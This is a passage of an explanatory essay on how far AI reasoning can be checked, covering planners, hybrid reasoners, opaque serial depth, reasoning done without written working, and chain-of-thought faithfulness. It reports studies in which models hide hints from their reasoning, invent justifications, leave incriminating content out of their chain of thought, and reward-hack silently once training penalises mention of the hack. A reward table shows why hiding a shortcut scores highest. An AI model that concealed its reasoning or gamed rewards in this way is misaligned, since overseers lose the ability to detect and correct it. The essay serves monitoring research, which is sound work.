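The best language model tested solved more tasks than the competition's winning planners, only a few years after GPT-3.5 had solved none. Newer models may well do better. But results varied widely between domains. All three planners solved all 45 elevator tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36. In a domain about preparing sandwiches for children with allergies, Gemini solved 44 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 23. Rudin's rule would therefore lead to different conclusions in different domains.

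Replacing names with random strings does not affect a planner, which treats names only as labels. The models use the meaning of the names, though Gemini 3.1 Pro relies on it much less than the others. Its reasoning text shows that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, and it may have benefited from similar tasks in its training data. In the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total when the names were random. By contrast, *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that a language model planning directly solved none of the tasks in two renamed benchmarks, while a hybrid system built around a small open model solved 74% and 79%.

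How a system fails matters to an inspector as much as how often it fails. A classical planner that runs out of time or memory returns nothing, whereas a language model may return a plan that looks complete but contains an impossible step, so someone has to check every plan the model produces. Language models also use far more computing power. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory.

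The benchmark also leaves out much of the work, because both sides receive a finished domain file. In a plant, someone first has to write down the valves, the actions and their preconditions. A language model can help, but it makes mistakes. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, had six models translate goals written by video game testers, and the models got between 4% and 8% of them wrong.

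### A hybrid: the model extracts facts and the rules decide

Another way to combine the two is to have the language model read the text and have written rules determine the conclusion. In *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) tested this with ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them. An expert writes the ontology and adds rules for the conclusion. The language model finds the relevant things in a text and decides whether each relation in the ontology holds. A conventional program called a reasoner then applies the rules to these facts.

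One of the tasks was to recognise hearsay, which US courts generally exclude as evidence. A statement is hearsay if someone made it outside the current trial and a party offers it to prove that it is true. Suppose a witness testifies that Susan told her Tom was in town, and a lawyer offers this to prove that Tom was in town. The model extracts Susan's statement, marks it as made out of court, identifies the disputed issue, and labels the statement as offered to prove its own content. All the conditions hold, so the reasoner classifies it as hearsay. In another case, Arthur told Bill in English that he thought Mary had robbed the bank, and a lawyer offers this to prove that Arthur knew English. This statement was also made out of court, but the rule does not apply because the lawyer isn't offering it to prove that Mary robbed the bank.

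The system saves every extracted fact with a short justification. If a classification is wrong, a reviewer can see which fact caused it and compare that fact with the text. The model also writes the justifications, so they may not reflect how it reached its decision. The model's computation is still hidden, but it now produces small yes-or-no answers that a person can check one at a time.

| | Rule-based planner | Language model | Hybrid |
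| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where a step or conclusion comes from | A named rule | A computation that nobody can read | A named rule, applied to facts from the model |
| Same output for the same input | Yes, with fixed settings | Not reliably | Only if the model extracts the same facts |
| Search for missing cases | Possible for conditions in the rules | No rules to search | Possible for conditions in the rules |
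| Repairing a fault | Change the rule | Retrain or change the prompt, with uncertain side effects | Change the rule, unless the model misread the text |
| Requests in ordinary language | Someone has to translate them | Yes | Yes |

Sadowski and Chudziak tested the hybrid with eleven language models on three tasks, each with 94 test cases: identifying hearsay, deciding whether a scientific abstract describes a method being applied to a given problem, and deciding whether a statement about who may join a clinical trial follows from the trial's criteria. They used the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of positive answers that are right) and recall R (the share of actual positives that the system finds) as 2PR/(P + R). The hybrid averaged 79.8%, against 75.2% when the models answered directly after seeing a few solved examples and 74.1% when they reasoned step by step. Nine of the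 eleven models improved on average.

To find out what the reasoner contributed, the researchers also had the models extract the facts and then draw the conclusion themselves. The average fell to 70.1%, lower even than when the models answered directly. This is surprising, because each rule only requires a handful of conditions to hold together. The reasoner raised the score by about 20 points on the clinical trial task. It made almost no difference on hearsay, probably because the hard part there is interpreting the text, and a reasoner cannot correct a fact that the model got wrong. The average also fell by five points when the researchers added a cross-check, in which the models judged each key condition and its opposite, such as "out of court" and "in court".

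The hybrid found 84.7% of the true positives, up from 69.0% with direct answers, but about one in five of its positive answers was wrong. The way an engineer words the rule determines whether a missed positive or a false positive is worse. If the model misses a fact, the rule does not apply. A pump rule should therefore conclude "safe to unbolt" from a list of confirmed facts, so that a missed fact stops the job. A rule that concluded "dangerous" from a list of warning signs would let the job go ahead whenever the model missed one.

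Three anonymous reviewers of Sadowski and Chudziak's paper for the Semantic Web Journal asked for major revisions in April and May 2026. Their objections included the small test sets, the simple rules, and the lack of any estimate of how long the ontologies took to write. They also wanted an example of a failure that the saved facts had helped to diagnose, which is what an inspector would most want.

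The approach also needs a task that rules can settle. Sadowski and Chudziak tried it on diagnosing upper respiratory infections from symptoms and patient history, where it scored 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1, while direct answers scored 0.979. The models had extracted the facts correctly, but the same symptoms can fit several illnesses, and the diagnostic criteria don't indicate which is most likely. This is strong evidence against using fixed criteria for such a task, but it doesn't refute Rudin, because she also recommends scoring systems, which add up a few points for each feature and can learn from data how likely each outcome is. Such a system might do well on a list of symptoms, but it is much harder to see how it could write the steps for isolating a leaking valve.

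## How much of a task can a model break down without writing it out?

A language model can take steps that appear nowhere in its output, whereas a planner that runs on written rules can show which rule produced each step. For example, given the word "fast" and a few examples of the desired kind of answer, even a small model can reply "Slow" without writing anything in between. This takes two steps, finding the opposite and capitalising it, and researchers have found traces of both inside a single pass through the network.

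### Two steps in a single pass

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, built 15 two-step tasks of this kind. In one, the model gives a country's capital in lower case. In another, it gives the first letter of the last item in a list. In others, it translates a word's opposite into French or Spanish. Each prompt contained five solved examples, showing only the input and the final answer, followed by a new input. The researchers ran 500 prompts per task on four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights.

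The researchers first used a method called layer masking. All four models are transformers, the standard design for language models, in which an operation called attention brings information from earlier tokens into the processing of the current one. The researchers blocked attention to the five examples from a chosen layer onward, and repeated the test with the block starting one layer later each time. When the block started at the first layer, the models received nothing from the examples and could not work out the task. When it started near the last layer, they answered as usual. In between, they often gave a half-finished answer, such as "slow" in lower case. By that depth, the network had picked up from the examples that it should give opposites, but not that it should capitalise them. If it had picked up the whole task at once, its answers would have gone straight from useless to correct.

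Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another to find out what they contribute. Yang and colleagues averaged the activations at the last token over 100 prompts for a two-step task. They then gave the model one of the two subtasks alone, with no examples, and replaced its activations at one layer with that average. They scored the effect as

strength = (accuracy with patch − accuracy without examples) / (accuracy with examples − accuracy without examples)

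A score of 1 means the patch helps as much as the five examples do, and 0 means it does not help. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average over six representative tasks was 0.66. The two halves of a task often scored very differently. For example, activations from the task of turning "fast" into "Slow" scored 0.92 for finding opposites but only 0.24 for capitalising. Each score comes from the layer where it was highest, which somewhat inflates the numbers.

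The third method, the logit lens, shows roughly what the model would write if it stopped at an earlier layer. At the end of a pass, the model multiplies its activations by a matrix that turns them into a score for every token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the activations of an earlier layer. In the middle layers, the half-finished answer ("slow") ranked high, and a few layers later the final answer ("Slow") ranked above it.

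The pattern was less clear on more realistic instructions. In 69 prompts that asked for a text with requirements about its format, content and tone, the researchers masked only the requirements, and another language model graded the answers. Compliance with the format requirements jumped between layers 17 and 20, while compliance with the content and tone requirements rose gradually.

These experiments are good evidence that a network can complete an intermediate step without writing it down, but much weaker evidence about a job like isolating a pump. Yang and colleagues chose tasks whose two halves were easy to tell apart, and they warn that similar subtasks would be harder to separate and that larger models may work differently. They also knew which intermediate answer to look for, and it was usually a single word. Nobody knows what the intermediate results of a pump isolation would look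 like inside a network, or whether they would correspond to words, so finding nothing about pressure with the logit lens would not prove that the network had left pressure out of its computation.

### Why hidden steps are not like rules

In the planning method open-1, "confirm zero pressure" is a line of text that an engineer can find, read and change. The "slow" in the middle layers is a pattern across thousands of numbers, each of which is also part of many other patterns. According to the widely studied superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have units by letting the patterns overlap.

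Suppose a network has only two units to represent three facts about a pump. It uses the values (1, 0) for "hot", (0, 1) for "leaking valve" and (0.7, 0.7) for "under pressure". An inspector who reads 0.7 in the first unit cannot tell whether the pump is under pressure or just fairly hot. A hot pump with a leaking valve produces (1, 1), which looks like a pump under high pressure. The scheme works well enough if the facts rarely occur together. A real network has far more units and represents far more facts.

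An engineer therefore cannot repair a hidden step by editing one unit, because the change would affect every other pattern that uses it. The network also has no list of conditions that a checker could search for gaps, as one did for the cancer program ONCOCIN. Yang and colleagues could locate the depth at which a subtask appears, but this does not reveal the rule that the network applies. Researchers have built tools to separate overlapping patterns and translate them into words, though the tools' output needs checking too.

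### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to put an upper limit on how many steps a model can fit into one pass. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do between points that a person can read. It counts only operations that have to happen one after another. A thousand independent multiplications add one step to the depth because a network can do them all at once, while ten multiplications that each need the previous result add ten.

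The researchers count the steps by treating the network as a circuit of simple operations. Each operation combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The number of steps, called the depth, is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Adding up n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, because the circuit can add the numbers in pairs, all at the same time, then add those sums in pairs, and so on.

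The worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative result with zero.

| Part of the network | Operations on the longest path | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First hidden layer | Multiply (1), replace negatives (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply (1), add four numbers (2), replace negatives (1) | 4 |
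| Output | Multiply (1), add four numbers (2) | 3 |
| Whole network | | 9 |

Doubling the width of each hidden layer to eight units would add one step to each of the two sums, bringing the depth to 11. Widening layers adds little depth compared with adding layers, each of which adds several steps.

Strictly, a network's depth is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, excluding circuits of absurd size, such as a table listing the output for every possible input. Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest one. Any circuit that does the job gives an upper limit, though, and the network's own layout provides one. For Google's Gemma 3 models, with T as the number of tokens, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these limits by hand:

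| Model | Upper limit on depth | At the longest text it accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds 20 steps to the largest model's limit. Each of the 11,662 steps is a single arithmetic operation, not a step of reasoning. Even capitalising a word seems to take several layers.

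The design of the network affects how quickly the limit grows. Let L be the number of layers and D the number of values in the activations for each token. Leaving out constant factors, the depth grows as

standard transformer: L × (log T + log D)

recurrent network: (L + T) × log D

In a standard transformer, a hidden computation ends when the model produces a token, because a person can read the token. A recurrent network also passes activations directly from one token's processing to the next, so a hidden computation can run the whole length of the text. If the text's length T grows from a thousand tokens to a million, log₂ T only doubles, from about 10 to 20, while T grows a thousandfold. Some experimental designs feed the last layer's activations back into the first layer in place of a written token. If nobody can read those activations, each repetition adds another full pass to the hidden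 computation. The depth has no limit if the model has a permanent memory that nobody can read.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect long plans to need written reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to planning in Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions with uncertain results. If a widely believed conjecture is true, shallow circuits cannot solve this problem in general, however much they do in parallel. But the theory concerns how difficulty grows as problems get larger, so we can't use it to determine whether a ten-step isolation job is already too long for one pass.

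### Which states count as readable?

The depth also depends, sometimes greatly, on which internal states a person can read. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, starts from a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, rather than writing one token after another. Each revision passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

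*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives two upper limits on the model's depth, depending on whether people can read what passes between revisions. If they can't, the limit is 608,016 steps, 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model, which writes token by token. If they can, the limit is 23,571 steps, or 1.1 times. The larger figure assumes all 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would cut that figure to about a third.

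To find out which figure is more accurate, the researchers stripped each vector down to its most probable tokens. Scores on coding, mathematics and science tests held up when they kept only the top eight tokens, or only the tokens with a probability of at least 3%, so the model did not need the rest of the vector for these tests. On 800 requests from real users, most of the tokens that passed the probability cut-off matched or resembled the final text at the same position or nearby. The top-eight version contained many tokens that made no sense, often because the model was already almost certain of one token and the other seven were arbitrary.

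The lower figure therefore seems more accurate for this model. The process is still hard to follow, even with readable snapshots, because later words in the block can influence earlier ones. A model of this type could settle on "unbolt the casing" first and then fill in the steps before it. Engels and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to other designs, because DiffusionGemma has a feature that keeps its vectors close to ordinary tokens.

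Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, prefer a rule that developers can apply before they train a model. A state counts as readable only if it consists of tokens that got their meanings from pretraining on material people understand, and if the design does not later use those tokens to encode something else. A vector that blends several tokens does not qualify, so DiffusionGemma would probably get the higher figure, even though the tests suggest people can mostly read its vectors.

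The rule can also be too generous, because under this definition reinforcement learning never changes a model's depth, even if it makes the reasoning text illegible. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a number that separates today's designs from much deeper ones. They find that depth in open models mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. A design that passed unread activations from token to token could increase depth greatly.

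### Solving problems with no written working

A model's depth limits how long its hidden computation can be, but doesn't determine how much the model achieves within that limit. To measure this, researchers give models problems and require them to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. They convert the results into a 50% time horizon, the kind of measure METR uses.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* applies this method to an OpenAI model released in September 2026. It uses 37 benchmarks from an earlier study called *Think Fast*, which had put the horizon of GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, at 3 minutes. *Think Fast* had also forecast that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. For Astra, the answer depends heavily on how the testers treat the data:

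| Treatment of the 31 short-answer benchmarks | 50% horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Use the results as they are | 2.5 hours |
| Add ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, all failed | 18.7 minutes |
| Remove benchmarks where results hardly vary between questions | 9.2 minutes |

The estimates differ because the benchmarks contain too few long tasks, and without failures on long tasks, the testers cannot tell where the fitted curve drops. Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the 37 benchmarks. Because it failed so few of the longer tasks, the 95% interval for the first estimate runs from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task in the set. The estimate with imaginary benchmarks relies on assumed failures. It would be surprising if a model could solve a four-day problem without any written reasoning, but nobody has shown that Astra would fail every two-hour problem, and a commenter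 objected that the fitted curve did not predict that it would. Removing the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered errs in the other direction because it discards much of the evidence of success. The testers' best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

The ability also varies widely between tasks, which a single number doesn't show. Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten look-ups, where each answer leads to the next question. Ten look-ups is a much longer hidden sequence than the two steps of "fast" to "Slow". GPT-5.5 got 63% of the chains right. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, accuracy rose from 1% to 55%. But Astra solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, a similar number puzzle. Among the benchmarks whose data allowed a separate estimate, the horizons ranged from 15 seconds to 2.6 hours, with a median of two to three minutes.

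At an 80% success rate, the horizon drops to only about 1 to 1.5 minutes, so Astra is far from reliable when it doesn't write out its reasoning. But if it can often do several minutes' work unseen, an inspector who reads a short chain of thought has only weak evidence that little reasoning took place. Writing the list for opening a pump, for example, could take an experienced fitter only a few minutes.

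The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, measured the same ability with mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Astra solved problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models tested before it, the figure was at most about 6 minutes. On the *Think Fast* benchmarks, Astra's figure for competition mathematics alone was 15 or 24 minutes, depending on the statistic. The two results are compatible because the problems differ and the minutes depend on whose working time is used. Neither result comes from tasks like isolating equipment, where much of the difficulty lies in knowing the particular plant.

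Text that contains no reasoning can also help a model. When the testers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition problem, Astra's accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers are unrelated to the problem, but they give the network more positions at which to compute in parallel. They hardly change its opaque serial depth, so depth alone cannot predict how much work a model does without writing it out.

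### Recurrent depth and GPT-6 Astra

A developer can lengthen the hidden computation without adding weights by using recurrent depth. A network with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. For example, a 60-layer network that runs 20 of its layers four times would pass each token through 40 + 4 × 20 = 120 layers, twice as many as if it ran each layer once.

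Recurrent depth differs from the recurrent networks described above, which pass activations from one token to the next. In a looped transformer, the loop can end when the model produces a token. Depth then grows with the number of loops, not the length of the text, so looping is a much smaller change than recurrence across tokens.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer. OpenAI has acknowledged using recurrent depth but has not published the design. Its chief scientist has said that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", according to a statement that Sheffield and colleagues quote. If that is right, Astra does not have the enormous depth of a design that carries unread activations through a whole text. The statement leaves room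 for loops, however, and without a figure for GPT-4 outsiders cannot turn it into a number of steps.

OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there, but it saw no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI attributes the decline in monitorability to Astra's greater general capability and denies that recurrent depth or direct training pressure on the reasoning text caused it.

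The horizon estimates partly fit that explanation. The best guess rose by a factor of five to thirteen from GPT-5.5 to Astra, which seems like a lot for a model no more than twice as deep as GPT-4. But nobody knows how the horizon changes with depth, and a modest increase in depth might matter a great deal for the long-chain tasks where Astra improved most. Settling the question would require two versions of the model that differ only in the loops, and only OpenAI can train them.

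### The effect of training

Two months later, OpenAI published a broader study of what makes reasoning text more or less useful to an observer, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026). It covers pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models. Wang, Low and colleagues measured how well a model performs without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains.

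The result for pretraining concerns perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining did better without written reasoning. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four tokens. Some changes to architecture also improved performance without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could instead increase a model's control over its reasoning text.

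The finding about architecture does not contradict what OpenAI said about Astra, because a design can help a model work without written reasoning and still not be the main cause of a particular decline. But the finding makes the design harder to dismiss as a factor. The finding about perplexity may matter more in the long run, because pretraining aims to lower perplexity, and developers cannot avoid this effect just by ruling out one unusual design. draganover collects evidence of the same relationship and urges every leading laboratory to publish its own figures. A correlation between models is weaker evidence than an experiment, because models with lower perplexity tend to differ in other ways too, such as size.

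Wang and colleagues call both of their measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. AISI's tests of new models before their release gave results consistent with this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". For example, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving certain content out of their reasoning when testers told them to, although they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words, as 凤凰网科技 reports. Those tests used explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figure for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

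Reasoning text is only one source of evidence, though. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. If the model wrote no reasoning, a supervisor can still compare the assistant's finished list with the plant's isolation procedure, but loses a way to find out why the pressure check is missing. Written reasoning gives the supervisor an explanation to examine, but it may not be the true one.

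## Does the written breakdown match how the model worked?

Nobody can read a model's internal computation and compare it line by line with the reasoning text, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They change something the model reads or writes, see how the answer changes, and check whether the reasoning text accounts for the change.

### Planting a hint

Suppose testers ask the maintenance assistant for lists for 100 pumps, and all 100 lists include the pressure check. They then repeat the requests with an added line, supposedly from the maintenance log, stating that the pump is already depressurised. If 40 of the new lists omit the check, the line probably caused the omissions. If the written reasoning for only ten of those 40 lists mentions the log, it was faithful about this influence a quarter of the time. The testers don't need access to the model's internals, because they added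 the line themselves.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a way to check whether a model's explanation mentions what influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they biased models, for example by arranging the correct answers in a prompt's solved examples in a regular pattern or by attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted accordingly, but their explanations did not mention the cause.

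Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours (A), or fake metadata containing an answer. When the models used a hint, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average and R1's 39%. One group of hints included a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system, followed by the answer. Claude mentioned hints in this group 41% of the time and R1 19%. Reasoning that left out a hint the model had used was on average substantially longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving hints out to be brief.

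In a second experiment, Anthropic trained a model by rewarding it for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to do so on more than 99% of the questions, but in most of the test settings its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. It often made up a justification. In one example, a medical question asks what raises the risk of cancer, and the model writes a long argument for fish after a hint points to that answer. An assistant that gave a fitter a convincing technical argument for skipping the pressure check would be more dangerous than one that gave no reason.

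Both models are old, and newer results vary widely. Young ran the test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions and six types of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, R1 may have changed in the meantime, and his judge probably counted more remarks as acknowledgements.

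Young's second way of judging used a program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "the professor said", counted any match as faithful, and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Faithful according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Faithful according to phrase search and panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
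| Metadata contains the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The methods differ most on the professor because the phrase search counted any mention of him, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on his opinion. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models with the phrase search and seventh with Claude. If a plant chose its assistant by such a ranking, its choice would depend largely on which method was used.

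A cruder keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but it may instead exist because answers are short and nobody asked the models to list their influences. Either way, a fitter who sees only the finished list misses most of the signs of the hint.

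A hint test covers only one influence that the testers thought of, so reasoning that mentions the log may still be wrong about everything else. Some changes of answer may also have nothing to do with the hint. Young ran each question only once without a hint, and a model whose answer varies between runs could give the hinted one by chance. The test would then count its reasoning as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint. The kind of hint also matters. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Most of the material a plant gives its assistant, such as manuals and logs, is meant to help, so the lower figure may be more relevant.

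### Cutting the reasoning short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut a model's written reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, then had the model answer from the altered version. If testers change "the discharge valve is closed" to "open" in the assistant's reasoning and the list stays the same, the list did not depend on that sentence.

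The models' answers depended heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. Paraphrasing the reasoning suggested that its exact wording did not matter much. Larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most of the tasks. Young found no clear link between size and faithfulness, but he compared models from different developers, whose training differs in many ways.

This test can mislead when the answer stays the same. The model did not need the altered sentence, but that sentence may still accurately describe something the network also worked out internally. A model can also correct an inserted mistake without mentioning it, or recover a deleted fact from the surrounding sentences, in which case the test makes the reasoning look less important than it was.

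Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) used task decomposition to make reasoning more faithful, having models split a question into subquestions, answer each one separately, and use those answers to reach a conclusion. Young reports that this improved faithfulness, judged by how well the intermediate steps agreed with the final outputs. A suggestion in the original question cannot influence the answer to a subquestion that does not repeat it. The assistant might receive only the question "How can a fitter confirm that this casing holds no pressure?", without the request for a short list that may have led it to drop the check. The written answers then have to carry the result from one part of the job to the next, although nobody can read the computation that produces each answer.

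### Finding the step that decided the answer

A model may also keep writing after it has settled on an answer. Boppana and colleagues (2026) call such text "performative" in *Reasoning Theater*. A reader sees doubts and second checks, but the answer no longer depends on them.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step matters. They stopped the reasoning at a given point, had the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached the answer it had originally given. They then did the same with the next step included. Let s be the text so far and a the next step. The step's importance, which researchers in reinforcement learning call its advantage, is

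A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V is the chance of reaching the original answer from s, and Q is the chance after adding a. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote twice that it might have made an error, and the two sentences look almost equally important on the page. The first left the chance unchanged. The second, in which the model found a wrong sign in a point's position, raised it from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

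With only 50 continuations, the estimated chance can easily be off by seven percentage points or more, so the researchers looked for lasting jumps. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the chance by more than ten points. On mathematics problems, 1.8% of the steps written by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, met this standard.

Language models then tried to find the consequential steps by reading the text. Larger models did better than chance, but even the best scored far below the limit set by measurement noise. Training models for this task helped, mainly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps that the trained models rated most important, 55–60% were consequential in wrong solutions, but only 8–16% in correct ones. Part of the difference may be because the mistake in a wrong solution is often in the step that states the final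 answer, and that step is easy to spot.

The models that wrote the reasoning had at most 8 billion weights and worked mostly on mathematics, so the percentages may not carry over to an industrial assistant. A step can also be necessary even if its advantage is zero. If the assistant would write "confirm zero pressure" in nearly every continuation, adding the sentence doesn't change the result, but the job still depends on that step. The measure identifies steps where the result was uncertain, which are not always the steps that keep a fitter safe.

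Du and colleagues also found that more capable models were more often likely to answer correctly before they wrote anything. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote its usual long reasoning, the chance of ending with the correct answer stayed above 50% from the first step on in 61% of its responses. With the long reasoning switched off, the figure was 24%. A model can therefore write long, careful reasoning for a result it was already likely to reach.

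### Changing the facts that an explanation cites

Testers can also treat an explanation as a prediction. If the assistant says it included the pressure check because the liquid in the pump is hot and flammable, testers can request the same job for a pump that carries cold water. If the check is still there, the liquid was at most one of the reasons.

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores such comparisons with a function φ. In its simplest form, φ is 0 when a set of the model's responses is consistent and −1 when it is not. One of the responses can be the model's description of its own behaviour. An average of −0.2 would mean that the model's behaviour contradicted its explanations in one comparison out of five.

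Some explanations, such as "I included the check for safety reasons", are too vague to test this way because they fit almost any list. Changing the liquid may also change other things, such as which manual the assistant draws on. An explanation that predicts the behaviour may still describe the computation wrongly, just as a driver can predict what the brake pedal does while misunderstanding the hydraulics. Such an explanation could often be good enough for a plant, as long as its predictions also hold for unusual jobs.

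### Legible, faithful and monitorable text

Text is legible if a reader can follow it, and faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the result. The argument for fish was legible but unfaithful. Monitorability depends on what an observer can learn from the text, and even unfaithful text can be useful for this. In Anthropic's training experiment, some of the reasoning switched abruptly from the correct answer to the hinted one without justification. It never mentioned the hint, but a supervisor who noticed the switch could have withheld the answer. Conversely, Young cites work by Meek and colleagues showing that models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor, because their reasoning leaves out key factors.

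*Monitoring Monitorability* tested observers directly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) takes a simpler approach and scores the text for legibility and coverage. Legibility is how easily a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is how fully the text contains the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Any capable language model can assign the scores from a standard prompt, so developers can track them across versions and treat a drop as a warning. High scores are less informative, because a well-made false justification is also easy to follow and leads to the stated answer.

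### When training penalises the reasoning text

Developers could try to improve reasoning text by rewarding text that looks good or penalising text that looks bad. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is taking shortcuts to earn a high score without doing the task as intended.

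*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of the run, which was not part of any production model, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms in the reasoning, fell by 61%. Features typical of hacking became 26% more common in the solutions, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, though both runs were small.

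The problem looks worse when the figures are combined. Suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start, about 11 of them silently. If hacking grew in line with its typical features, the model hacked 126 tasks at the end, about 46 silently. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while someone counting suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

Suppose, for example, that a model gets one point for passing a programming test and loses half a point if its reasoning mentions a shortcut.

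| What the model does | Average reward |
| --- | --- |
| Makes an honest attempt, which passes 60% of the time | 0.6 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.5 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1.0 |

When reasoning that mentions the shortcut is penalised, runs that use the shortcut without mentioning it score highest, so training makes them more common. The model need not intend to deceive, because some runs leave the shortcut out of the text by chance. Without the penalty, the shortcut earns a full point whether or not the reasoning mentions it, so the reward doesn't favour leaving it out.

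The same could happen at the plant if supervisors rate the assistant's reasoning and a developer trains on the ratings. The training would reward text that sounds careful, whether or not the lists become safer. Google's stated policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This preserves the reasoning as a source of evidence, but it means leaving suspicious passages in place and correcting the behaviour in some other way.

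### Evidence or explanation?

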